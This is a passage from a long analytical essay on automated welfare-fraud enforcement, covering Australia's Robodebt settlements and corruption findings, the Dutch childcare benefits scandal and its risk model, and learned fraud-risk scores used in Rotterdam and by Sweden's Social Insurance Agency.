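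The first class-action settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, provided A$112 million for interest and legal costs. After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence about what officials had known, the claimants' lawyers appealed to reopen the deal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, described as the largest class-action settlement in Australian history. Legal and administrative costs bring the total for the second settlement to as much as A$548.5 million.

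Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered, which works out at A$3,800 each on average. Beach thanked two mothers, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

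### Two findings of corruption and no prosecutions

An Australian Public Service Commission taskforce found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services, committed 12 of those breaches, including failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice about the scheme.

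The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would add nothing of value (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). It did open an investigation in April 2025. Its March 2026 report, *Operation Myrtleford*, finds serious corrupt conduct by two officials and clears the other four people, including Campbell and Morrison.

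Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the cabinet committee, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no new law was needed. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman in 2017 by leaving out the 2014 legal advice and then misrepresenting it.

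Neither will face prosecution on the commission's referral. The commission reached its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the best evidence came from what the two had told the commission under examination, which prosecutors cannot use against them.

The Royal Commission had accused Morrison of knowingly allowing the cabinet to be misled, according to the Canberra Daily's report on the previously sealed chapter of referrals. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the new findings and maintained that income averaging was a longstanding practice. He is right, but officers had normally averaged income after making enquiries, whereas Robodebt did so instead of making them.

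The government's treatment of people who speak up is still in dispute. In July 2026, a Services Australia employee alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

### Technology, deference or policy

Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee. She blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do. The comparison is misleading because the task was impossible. The computer divided correctly, but no software could have worked out fortnightly earnings from an annual total alone. Paul Henman, whose 2025 article Carney cites, argues that Robodebt was not a technological failure and points to a public service too eager to please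 ministers.

That goes a little too far, because automation made the policy affordable. Human Services was demanding old payslips from hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom would have had questions, and it could plausibly save money only if it needed very few staff to answer them. When the online system failed to work as planned, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff and could no longer achieve the savings. Averaging would have been wrong even if done by hand, but the department would probably have harmed far fewer people that way.

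Automation bias explains much less, because in most of the online cases no caseworker weighed the computer's figure against other evidence. In the manual version of 2015, staff used the same default because that was the procedure, and some of the compliance officers who saw the results objected. The Ombudsman deferred too readily to the departments' partly dishonest account of the scheme, not to the computer's output. Some senior officials may have been honestly overconfident in tax data, but that cannot explain why Withnell, who knew what the system would do, told colleagues otherwise, or why the department kept averaging after tribunal members had explained the mistake.

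Robodebt was mainly a failure of policy. The government decided to accept averaged income as proof of a debt, and to make claimants pay if they could not disprove it, after its own lawyers had questioned whether that was legal. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) describes a private member's bill now before the Australian parliament that would require human oversight of automated decisions, transparency and rights of review. Such oversight would have helped Robodebt's claimants only if staff had been allowed to ask employers for fortnightly income figures, and to drop the debt when they could not get them.

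## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Michigan and Australia, which took officials out of most of their decisions, the Netherlands had officials decide every application that a risk model selected. Parents still lost a whole year of childcare benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill.

The Dutch childcare benefit began in 2005. The tax administration's benefits department paid it in advance and settled the final amount later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the government's share at 33.3% of childcare costs for high earners and up to 96% for low earners. Parents paid the rest, known as the personal contribution. By 2019 the department had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay far more than their mistakes justified.

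Accounts of the scandal often run together five practices that began at different times and did different things.

| Practice | When | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing recovery | From the benefit's early years to October 2019 | Turned a small error into a debt for the whole year's benefit |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | From before 2013; reformed by 2021 | Closed off affordable repayment plans |
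| Group investigations | At some childcare agencies before 2013; with a special team, the CAF, from 2013 to 2019 | Stopped payments to all the parents at a suspect agency |
| Risk classification model | April 2013 to November 2019 | Chose applications for manual review |
| Fraud-signal register (FSV) | Closed in February 2020; a predecessor existed by 2013 | Stored suspicions about individuals |

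Two other Dutch systems, the data-linking programme SyRI and Rotterdam's welfare model, had no part in this scandal.

### How €80 became a debt of €11,520

When officials found an error in a parent's claim, they could set the benefit for the entire year at zero, even if the parent had only failed to pay part of the personal contribution. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) calls this the "all or nothing" approach.

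Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the government covers 96% of it, or €11,520. She should pay the other €480 but pays only €400. If the department reduced her benefit in proportion to the costs actually paid, she would have to return about €77. Under the department's all-or-nothing approach, she would have to return the full €11,520, 150 times as much.

The size of a parent's debt could then count against her. Parents who couldn't repay on the standard terms could ask for a plan based on what they could afford, but the department refused if it thought the debt arose from intent or gross negligence. Amnesty reports that the department applied the "intent or gross negligence" label by default to people it had marked as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000. It used the threshold to get through thousands of requests faster. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris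 van Financiën (2021), the junior minister in charge of benefits, acknowledged that officials had often applied the label without enough evidence, or too quickly once a debt passed a certain amount.

Once labelled, the mother had to repay in 24 monthly instalments of €480, each as much as her personal contribution for the whole year. If she fell behind, the department could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Michigan's rules also treated an overpayment as proof of intent, but in the Dutch case the all-or-nothing rule had first inflated the overpayment. Poorer families received larger benefits, so the same mistake left them with larger debts and took them past the threshold sooner.

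All of this could have happened without a computer. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is the country's highest administrative court, recommended a clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, in effect because a department with so many payments to make had to process them mechanically. Parliament considered adding such a clause but dropped the idea.

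The department sought rulings that would confirm its approach, and the Council of State upheld that approach for years, until 23 October 2019. In the inquiry committee's view, the administrative courts helped to sustain a harsher practice than the law prescribed. An appeal gives a claimant little protection if the court applies the same mistaken rule as the department. The Council of State apologised to parents in 2021, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

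### Guilt by childcare agency

Even before 2013, when the department suspected a childcare agency of fraud, it sometimes stopped the benefit of all the parents using that agency and then went through their records. In the spring of 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The fraud did not involve childcare benefit, but the affair led to stricter policy on all benefits. That summer the tax administration set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue "facilitators", the people who organise benefit fraud on a large scale.

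Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen's *Aanvullende Analyse CAF zaken* (2020) describes two phases in a CAF case. Investigators first looked into the agency, and the benefits department then assessed the parents who used it. Officials called their method "80/20", after a working assumption that about 80% of the parents in a suspect group were guilty.

In the best-known case, CAF 11, the group was about 300 parents who used an agency in Eindhoven. Even if the assumption had been right, about 60 of those families would have been innocent. The department stopped payments before investigating anyone individually, so it could not know which families were innocent or whether the true number was closer to 300. In 2019 an advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias" in the department. According to Nextens, the committee concluded that officials no longer distinguished between good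 and bad parents.

In late 2013, the social affairs ministry wanted to force poorly run childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the benefit of parents whose records contained errors so that the agencies would lose their income. The project proposal called these people "parents committing fraud", but also noted that the contracts or timesheets at most agencies contained inaccuracies. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, approved the plan. He later said he had not realised that action against the agencies would come mostly at the parents' expense.

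Former members of the CAF team reject much of the blame and fault the legislation. In Beroepseer's *Het verhaal van het CAF-team* (2023), they argue that the team's creation did not change how the department treated parents, and they point out that the state also compensates people harmed before 2013. The all-or-nothing rule did predate the team, but no law required the department to treat every parent at an agency as a suspect.

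The department also had a financial incentive to be severe. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup the same amount every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. This arrangement lasted until 2019. Cancelling a year's benefit over an €80 discrepancy contributed far more to the target than correcting the discrepancy.

The suspicion in the CAF cases came from people, so automation bias does not explain them. Officials used database queries to list the parents who used an agency, but the agency was under suspicion before anyone had looked at an individual claim.

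### What the risk model learned

The risk classification model, by contrast, scored individual applications for the risk of an error. The department ran it each month on pending new applications and changes, before paying out childcare and rent benefit. It sent those with the highest scores to its reviewers, as far as staffing allowed. It left out applications it had recently checked and those where nothing had changed.

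Analysts and enforcement staff used their experience to choose which characteristics, or indicators, to give the model. The model then calculated which combinations best separated correct applications from incorrect ones in a set of past examples, and recalculated them as staff added new examples. According to the Staatssecretaris's letter, it found correlations without anyone first establishing a cause.

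The letter gives the example of two people registered at one address. They may be a single parent and a child, which is normal for a childcare claim, or two adults with no children, which is less usual. The model therefore used the number of residents together with the number of children. The ministry says it cannot calculate how much any one indicator added to a score, because the indicators interacted in this way and their weights kept changing.

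One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the department's own documentation describes as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to a later ministerial letter, compares the people whom officials reviewed after selection with everyone who received childcare benefit. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives these figures:

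| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Average annual income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

Some of this imbalance would have appeared even without the nationality indicator. People on low incomes receive the highest benefits, so their errors can produce the largest debts. Nationality alone could not get an application selected, and most of those selected would probably have scored highly even if one of their characteristics had been different. But parents who lived in the country legally did not need Dutch nationality to qualify, so the indicator was not evidence of whether a claim met the rules. At most, it showed that the department had found more errors among foreigners in the past.

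The model's training examples were a poor guide to fraud. In 2013 the department trained it partly on cases from the predecessor of its fraud-signal register, after staff had checked and corrected them. Later examples included the outcomes of manual reviews, in which officials could reject a whole claim because of a missing document. A model trained on those outcomes learns to find people whose claims would be rejected this way. Some may be fraudsters, but others will be bad at paperwork, have recently moved or not read Dutch well.

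### What the reviewers saw and did

Amnesty describes the model as a black box to the officials who used it, because they could not see which information had produced a high score. Reviewers knew that an application was supposed to be risky but not what to look for, and they could ask for a few documents or for full proof covering a long period. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer, and in these cases the official may not have known either.

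Amnesty also writes that selection led to an immediate suspension of payments. According to later, more specific official accounts, new applicants received nothing until the review was over, while existing claimants who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount.

The benefits service published the outcomes of these reviews in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Between 2014 and 2019, officials carried out 26,054 reviews of childcare benefit claims selected by the model. They stopped the benefit in 39% of cases, lowered it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%.

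The 63% hit rate measures how often officials cut or stopped a benefit under rules that the government has since admitted were too strict. About a quarter of all the reviews concerned people whom the state now recognises as victims. A 63% hit rate would be excellent if it measured real errors, but the model's true precision is unknown.

Many parents lost their benefit because they had not supplied all the information requested. Officials were supposed to write to a parent for missing information, send a reminder if the reply was incomplete, and stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In about two-thirds of the cases where they stopped the benefit, they had sent the first letter but no reminder. For some types of cases, the department had a standard letter that reminded parents and stopped their benefit at the same time, which was unlawful.

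The best evidence on whether the computer's selection swayed the reviewers comes from a study of 2,400 old files, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Benefits service staff who had not worked on the model's cases recorded what the original reviewers had done, and two outside professors checked the study's design and results. The model had selected half the files. For childcare benefit, the comparison group was claims that a simple rule had selected for their high amounts.

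| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high amount |
|---|---|---|
| Official telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Reminder sent after a missing or incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Parent marked for manual review of future changes | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Parent later recognised as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

Reviewers were somewhat more careful with the cases the model selected than with those selected by a crude rule, although they also marked more of the model's parents for future checks. The number of later victims was almost the same in both groups. If officials had trusted the model more than the rule, the parents selected by the model would probably have fared worse.

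However, both groups reached the reviewers as high-risk cases, so officials may have been too suspicious of both, and the comparison would not have revealed it. To test for this, the department would have needed to mix in some randomly chosen claims without telling the reviewers which they were. The study also recorded only the steps officials took, not whether their decisions were right.

In the same sample, 67 of the 600 parents whom the model had selected objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. But over the whole period, parents objected after only about 6% of the model's childcare reviews, so most decisions were not reconsidered.

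### One victim in eight

The algorithm has become the best-known part of the scandal. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) attributes about 26,000 false accusations of deliberate fraud to a policy built on a "risk-detection algorithm", but according to official figures the model played a much smaller part.

From 2014 to 2019 the model selected 20,022 people for a review of their childcare benefit. By January 2024 the state had recognised 4,451 of them as victims, at least provisionally. The model had also selected another 988 victims for a review of their rent benefit, for a total of 5,439. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims in total. On these figures, the model had at some point selected about one in eight victims, or one in ten counting only childcare reviews.

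The share may be somewhat higher, because the first figure leaves out 2013 and anyone recognised since January 2024. The share may also overstate the model's role. A parent the model selected in 2016 could have lost her benefit two years earlier because of an investigation into her childcare agency.

The great majority of victims were therefore not selected by the model. Some were singled out because they used an agency under investigation, claimed a high amount or were on a watch list, and others had lost their benefit before the model existed. Amnesty International, whose report did much to make the model famous, calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it.

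The routes did overlap a little. In 2021 the ministry told parliament that the CAF investigations had not used the model. In April 2022 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) corrected this, saying that a screening team had added risk scores to its assessments of possible organised fraud, which could lead to a CAF investigation. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) reports that the accounting firm PwC then searched the records and found about half a dozen CAF cases that the scores had helped to start or shape. One of them involved 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit.

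The model still did harm, but its main effect was on who faced a ruinous review. More than a fifth of the people it selected for a childcare review became recognised victims, and its selections fell heavily on single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. A fair lottery would have spread the damage more evenly, but the department would still have demanded sums such as €11,520 for an €80 mistake.

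### How a suspicion became a record

The fraud-signal register, known by its Dutch initials FSV, held suspicions rather than findings. Staff at a reporting desk received tips and warnings about benefit claimants and chose which ones to enter, usually before any investigation had begun. The department also put about half of the people in the register on a watch list, so that each of their new applications or changes went to a reviewer. The ministry could not explain why some people went on the list and others did not.

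The risk model had no automatic connection to the register, and few parents went from the model to the register. Of the 600 childcare files from the model in the 2024 sample, 17 led to an entry in the register within a year, compared with 24 in the comparison group.

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, a study by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe at Delft University of Technology, examines how these parts combined to cause harm. It uses systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that assumes an accident can happen even when each component works as intended, because the components affect one another in ways that nobody controls. Analysts therefore map who controls what and what information each controller receives. The study finds three hazards in the tax administration.

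One hazard was that several divisions could add and update risk signals in the same register without co-ordination, each by its own standards. A caseworker who opened an entry could not easily tell who had made it, who had changed it or whether anyone had acted on it. As the divisions' procedures diverged, the data became less reliable, and an unchecked tip could look much like the result of an investigation.

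The watch list created a feedback loop. People on it faced more checks, so officials found more errors in their claims, including trivial ones. Until 2019, the department used data from the list to train and test its risk models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. If officials check anyone often enough, they will eventually find a mistake, and under the all-or-nothing rule one mistake could cost that person a year's benefit.

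Staff at the national debt collection centre misunderstood a tick box labelled "1x1". A tick meant that a case needed further assessment, but the staff had been misinformed and thought it meant that colleagues had already verified fraud. They then refused the people in these cases a personal repayment plan.

This is the closest the Dutch case comes to automation bias, since staff acted on a mark on a screen without verifying it. But they had been told, and believed, that somebody else had done the checking. By the definition Jovchevski and his colleagues propose, they were arguably mistaken rather than biased. Labelling the box more clearly would probably have prevented more of these refusals than training staff to be sceptical of computers.

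The Delft study is only two pages long and takes most of its facts from an earlier PwC investigation, so it is better read as a diagnosis than as new evidence. It doesn't estimate how many parents each hazard harmed. Its account of the tick box is still useful because an inquiry into ministers' decisions could easily miss such a fault.

### Two inquiries, two fines and a resignation

In August 2013, staff at the social affairs ministry reported that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had fallen for offers of "free childcare" and did not know that the rules forbade it. In 2014, the tax administration itself expressed concern about the all-or-nothing approach. The National Ombudsman published a report on CAF 11 in August 2017, but the next state secretary, Menno Snel, at first regarded the case as isolated. The all-or-nothing policy remained in place until late 2019.

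In December 2020, the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax administration and the courts. It found that no leading politician or official had recognised how serious the problems were or taken responsibility for them. Its terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, so it based its verdict of "unprecedented injustice" on the group investigations, the intent label and the all-or-nothing rule. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021.

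The Dutch Data Protection Authority examined issues the inquiry had left out. In July 2020 it ruled that using nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory, and the department permanently shut down the model that month. The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for this and other misuse of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the fraud-signal register. The tax administration paid these fines to another part of the state, and none of the money was for the parents.

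Parliament held a second inquiry because the first had established what happened but not why, according to *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the report published by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening in February 2024. The committee also examined the model and criticised the lack of statistically relevant risk indicators, the absence of any correction for bias and the spread of unlawfully processed data. It warned that the same thing could happen again. DutchNews.nl reports that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though that figure does not show how many would have stayed if their parents had kept the benefit.

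By the end of 2024 the benefits service was testing a new selection model for rent benefit. The service says a person must always assess the applications a model selects, but that was also true of the old model. The more valuable reforms are the end of the all-or-nothing rule, the withdrawal of the letter that stopped benefits without waiting for a reply, and the deletion of markers for extra scrutiny once they are a year old.

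### Compensation in 2026

The state has also had difficulty deciding who was wronged. Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply, though the state allowed some to apply late, and 69,577 had applied by the end of 2025. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that the recovery agency had by then assessed about 99.5% of them and recognised 43,753 as victims.

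Each victim receives at least €30,000, and roughly six in ten received no more than that. The average award is €40,418, which implies a total of about €1.77 billion. Parents can also claim for further losses.

The agency assessed applicants in two stages, first with a quick test and then with a full review, which used more documents and let parents tell their story. In the full review, it recognised about 14,740 victims whom it had missed in the quick test, a third of all victims. The quick test was part of an effort to help these families, but staff had little information at that stage and had not yet heard the parents' accounts.

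By the end of 2025 the agency had received 19,903 objections and closed 11,200. It aimed to clear the backlog of objections to the full reviews by the end of 2026, but warned that overlapping claims for further losses could delay this. In *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ergin and Palmen, 2025), an opposition member of parliament argues that thousands of victims are still waiting or living in poverty because the operation has failed. State secretary Sandra Palmen replies that every recognised victim has received €30,000.

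## Learned risk scores in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden

The national childcare model was one of several in Europe that learned from officials' past decisions whom to select. Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used models of the same general type, and outsiders examined all three unusually closely. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, did most of this work. It obtained Rotterdam's model, code and training data, and later got outcome data from Sweden and Amsterdam.

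In all three places, staff investigated flagged cases before refusing or cutting benefits. Most of the harm came from intrusive investigations of people who had done nothing wrong, and in Sweden some investigators suspected fraud from the start.

### How old suspicions become new scores

Like the childcare model, these models learned from past cases. Rotterdam's developers labelled people the city had already investigated "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The model then scored every current claimant by how closely they resembled the people labelled "yes fraud". A woman who has reported everything correctly can score highly because she shares her age, household and money troubles with people in that group.

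These labels exist only for people someone chose to investigate. Rotterdam chose some at random and others because of anonymous tips or themed checks, such as one on all the men in a particular postcode. Suppose 21% of men and 21% of women on benefits have broken a rule. The city investigates 500 men at random and finds 105 violations. It also investigates 500 women because of tips, and the tips are right half the time, so it finds 250. In the data, women appear to break the rules more than twice as often as men, although the true rates are equal. A model trained on this data will flag more women for investigation, including women nobody has reported, and the violations found will go into next year's training data.

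Lighthouse Reports had good reason to suspect such distortion in Rotterdam but could not tell which groups it affected. About half the people in the training data had a "yes fraud" label, compared with about 21% in a random sample of the city's claimants. The data covered 12,707 people, but only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other factor, and being young raised it.

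The label also covered honest mistakes. Rotterdam itself attributed many violations to a law that requires claimants to report small changes immediately, through a process many of them do not understand. As with the childcare model, difficulty with Dutch could therefore look like a sign of fraud.

### Caseworkers' notes as evidence

Rotterdam introduced its model in 2017 with the consulting firm Accenture and took over its development in 2018. The model used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree was a short series of yes-or-no questions about the claimant, and each new tree partly corrected the errors of those before it. The answer to one question determined which came next, so the effect of being a woman on the risk score, for example, depended on her other characteristics.

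The inputs to Rotterdam's model included the length of a claimant's last relationship, how often she had emailed the city and whether she played sports. About 20 inputs concerned her Dutch language skills. Another recorded her language as one of 265 codes. About half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city did not know what it meant.

Fifty-four of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED. Caseworkers judged, for example, whether a claimant's clothes and make-up suited a job application and how well she could persuade other people. Each assessment was one official's uncorroborated impression, and the manual for caseworkers did not mention that it would feed into a fraud score.

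The city also coded the general comment field as 1 if it contained any text and 0 if it was blank, so praise for a claimant's motivation counted the same as a complaint about it. Caseworkers were less likely to comment on the attitude of people with weak Dutch, and for one of the profiles Lighthouse Reports tested, the missing comment slightly raised the risk score.

A claimant has no document to disprove a caseworker's impression of her, and she is unlikely to try if she does not know it affects her score.

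### How a typical man becomes a suspect

The reporters took a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his characteristics a few at a time. He started at number 16,815 on a list of about 30,000 claimants, ordered from lowest to highest risk. Anyone above 27,000 could face an investigation.

| Change to the typical man | Places moved | New place |
|---|---|---|
| **Towards a struggling single mother** | | |
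| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |
| **Towards a recent migrant** | | |
| Migrant who speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| Shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| Caseworker doubts he will find a job | 3,290 | 28,746 |

None of these changes requires giving the city false information. How much each one affects the score depends on the order in which they are made, but in this order the migrant crosses the threshold only because of a caseworker's opinion about his job prospects.

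Lighthouse Reports ran a broader test, in which it made two copies of the training data, changed one characteristic for everyone and scored both copies. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the highest-scoring tenth, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. Parents were heavily overrepresented in that tenth of the real data, but changing only whether someone had a child made a much smaller difference. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that tend to go with parenthood.

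The test shows what raised a score but not whether the higher score was justified. Rotterdam refused to release investigators' findings for each group, so outsiders could not check whether people in the high-scoring groups had broken the rules more often.

### What Rotterdam gained from the scores

Rotterdam evaluated the model and found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the hit rate, investigating 1,000 people chosen by the model would uncover about 315 violations, including honest mistakes, compared with 210 if they were chosen at random. The other 685 people would have gone through an investigation that found no violation.

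Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing". The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because at the hit rate above, investigating the 10% of claimants with the highest risk scores would catch about 15% of all violations, compared with 10% if the same number were chosen at random.

That gain may not justify the harm investigations could cause. Some were only requests for a bank statement, but others involved home visits. In one case, investigators searched a mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. For some claimants, small errors led to large repayment demands or the loss of the whole benefit.

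A claimant chosen by lottery has done nothing to prompt a visit either, but the investigators know she was chosen by chance. If she was chosen for a high score, they may think they have a reason to suspect her. The reconstruction covers the scores but not the investigators' reasoning, so it doesn't show whether automation bias made them harsher.

Rotterdam argued that finding unreported changes early spares claimants larger debts later. It changed the model's inputs four times and suspended the model in 2021, after its own tests found bias it could not remove. It later accepted that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

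### Sweden's route from a score to suspected intent

In Sweden, the Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, refused to tell reporters anything about how its model worked, but its supervisory body, the ISF, released the outcomes of investigations. The agency used the model on applications for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child.

Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) describes two types of check. In a standard investigation, caseworkers allowed for the possibility of an honest mistake. A separate control department handled cases of suspected criminal intent, and the applicants with the highest scores went to it automatically. Its investigators could search social media accounts, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours.

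Försäkringskassan confirms part of this account. Its reply to its inspectorate, *Svar på ISF-rapport Kontrollutredningar vid misstänkta bidragsbrott* (2026), states that control investigations are for cases where someone is suspected of deliberately seeking or receiving money on false grounds. The reply does not discuss risk scores, so the evidence that high scores alone were enough to prompt such an investigation comes from Amnesty and Lighthouse Reports.

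Lighthouse Reports found that the agency did not separate mistakes from fraud at the scoring stage, so a high score could at most suggest that an application was wrong. The agency nevertheless sent the applicant to staff whose job was to investigate deliberate cheating. If this account is right, the agency presumed guilt when it assigned the case. No investigator had to trust the computer too much, because the procedure had already treated the score as grounds for suspicion.

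### Who was wrongly flagged in Sweden

The Swedish data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random sample makes this better evidence than Rotterdam's data, because researchers can use it to estimate how often each group made mistakes without relying on cases the model selected.

| Group and comparison | Likelihood of selection | Likelihood of selection when the application was correct | Precision |
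|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | about 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

The result for women is the hardest to defend, because the model selected them more often than men and was wrong about them more often, even though they made no more mistakes in the random sample.

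Precision was higher for the other three groups than for the people they were compared with, which the agency could cite in the model's favour. But people in those three groups who had submitted correct applications were still far more likely to be investigated.

Both can be true when groups make mistakes at different rates. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with 300 wrong applications in the first and 100 in the second. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the wrong applications, and half of the applications it flags are wrong. It therefore also flags 240 correct applications in the first group and 80 in the second. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but the model flags 34% of applicants who filed correctly in the first group, compared with 9% in the second.

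If the agency could lower the first group's figure to 9% while still catching the same number of wrong applications, about 79% of the flags in that group would be right, compared with 50% in the other. Flags would then no longer be equally reliable for both groups. When the groups' mistake rates differ and the model catches the same share of mistakes in each, only a perfect model can satisfy both standards.

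However, different mistake rates do not fully justify the Swedish model's selections. Lighthouse Reports found that all four groups made up a larger share of the people the model selected than of the people with mistakes in the random sample.

### The agency's defence

The agency did not dispute the analysis. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), Anders Viseth, who oversaw the agency's fraud algorithms, argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. A careful investigator can prevent a wrong refusal, but parents still waited for their money during the investigation, and some could not cover basic expenses.

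In a review of control investigations from 2024, across several benefits, the ISF found that investigators had documented and reasoned poorly and had shown too little regard for privacy during unannounced home visits. It also questioned whether some investigations had been impartial. The agency replied that it had since given staff more training and now required them to record why an unannounced visit was necessary.

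The agency had designed its own fairness test, but it was very lenient. A group failed the first step only if its share of the people selected was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. The reporters calculated that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed.

Försäkringskassan justified its scoring partly by the scale of fraud. It estimated that it wrongly paid out SEK 1.3 billion a year in temporary parental benefit, and that parents obtained SEK 800 million of this intentionally. Its caseworkers checked a random sample and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications, but they did not investigate intent. The agency instead counted two or more wrong days as fraud. That rule classified nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as fraud, while a threshold of four days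 would have cut the share to just over 6%. In a status report on benefit crime, the agency still put intentional errors at about SEK 800 million (Försäkringskassan, 2025).

Court outcomes give little support to such a high figure. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and reported 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, of which 24% ended in a conviction (166) or a plea bargain (83). Some of the other people may have cheated without leaving enough proof for a criminal court, but prosecutors still established far fewer frauds than the agency suspected.

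### Withdrawn without a ruling

The Swedish model is no longer in use. The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, partly because of the Lighthouse article. In September the agency told IMY that it had stopped using the machine-learning profile a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without deciding whether the scoring was lawful.

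The Swedish welfare agency told Computer Weekly that it had suspended its risk profile to check whether the profile complied with the EU's new AI law (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*). It also said that employers now supply data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. Unlike a risk score, an absence record concerns a particular day, so a parent can dispute it, but the agency still needs to check it.

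The withdrawal applied to one profile, and others may well still be in use. A few months before the withdrawal, Försäkringskassan (2025) reported to the government on its own use of AI. It described risk profiles as an effective tool that it used mostly to check people after payment, and said that machine learning played a limited part.

It is also unclear how well the agency understands the remaining risks. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, examined seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan. It found that they rarely based their work to prevent discrimination on an analysis of the risks in their own decisions, partly because they were unsure which personal data they could lawfully use. Complaints are a poor substitute for testing because people often cannot tell that an agency has discriminated against them.

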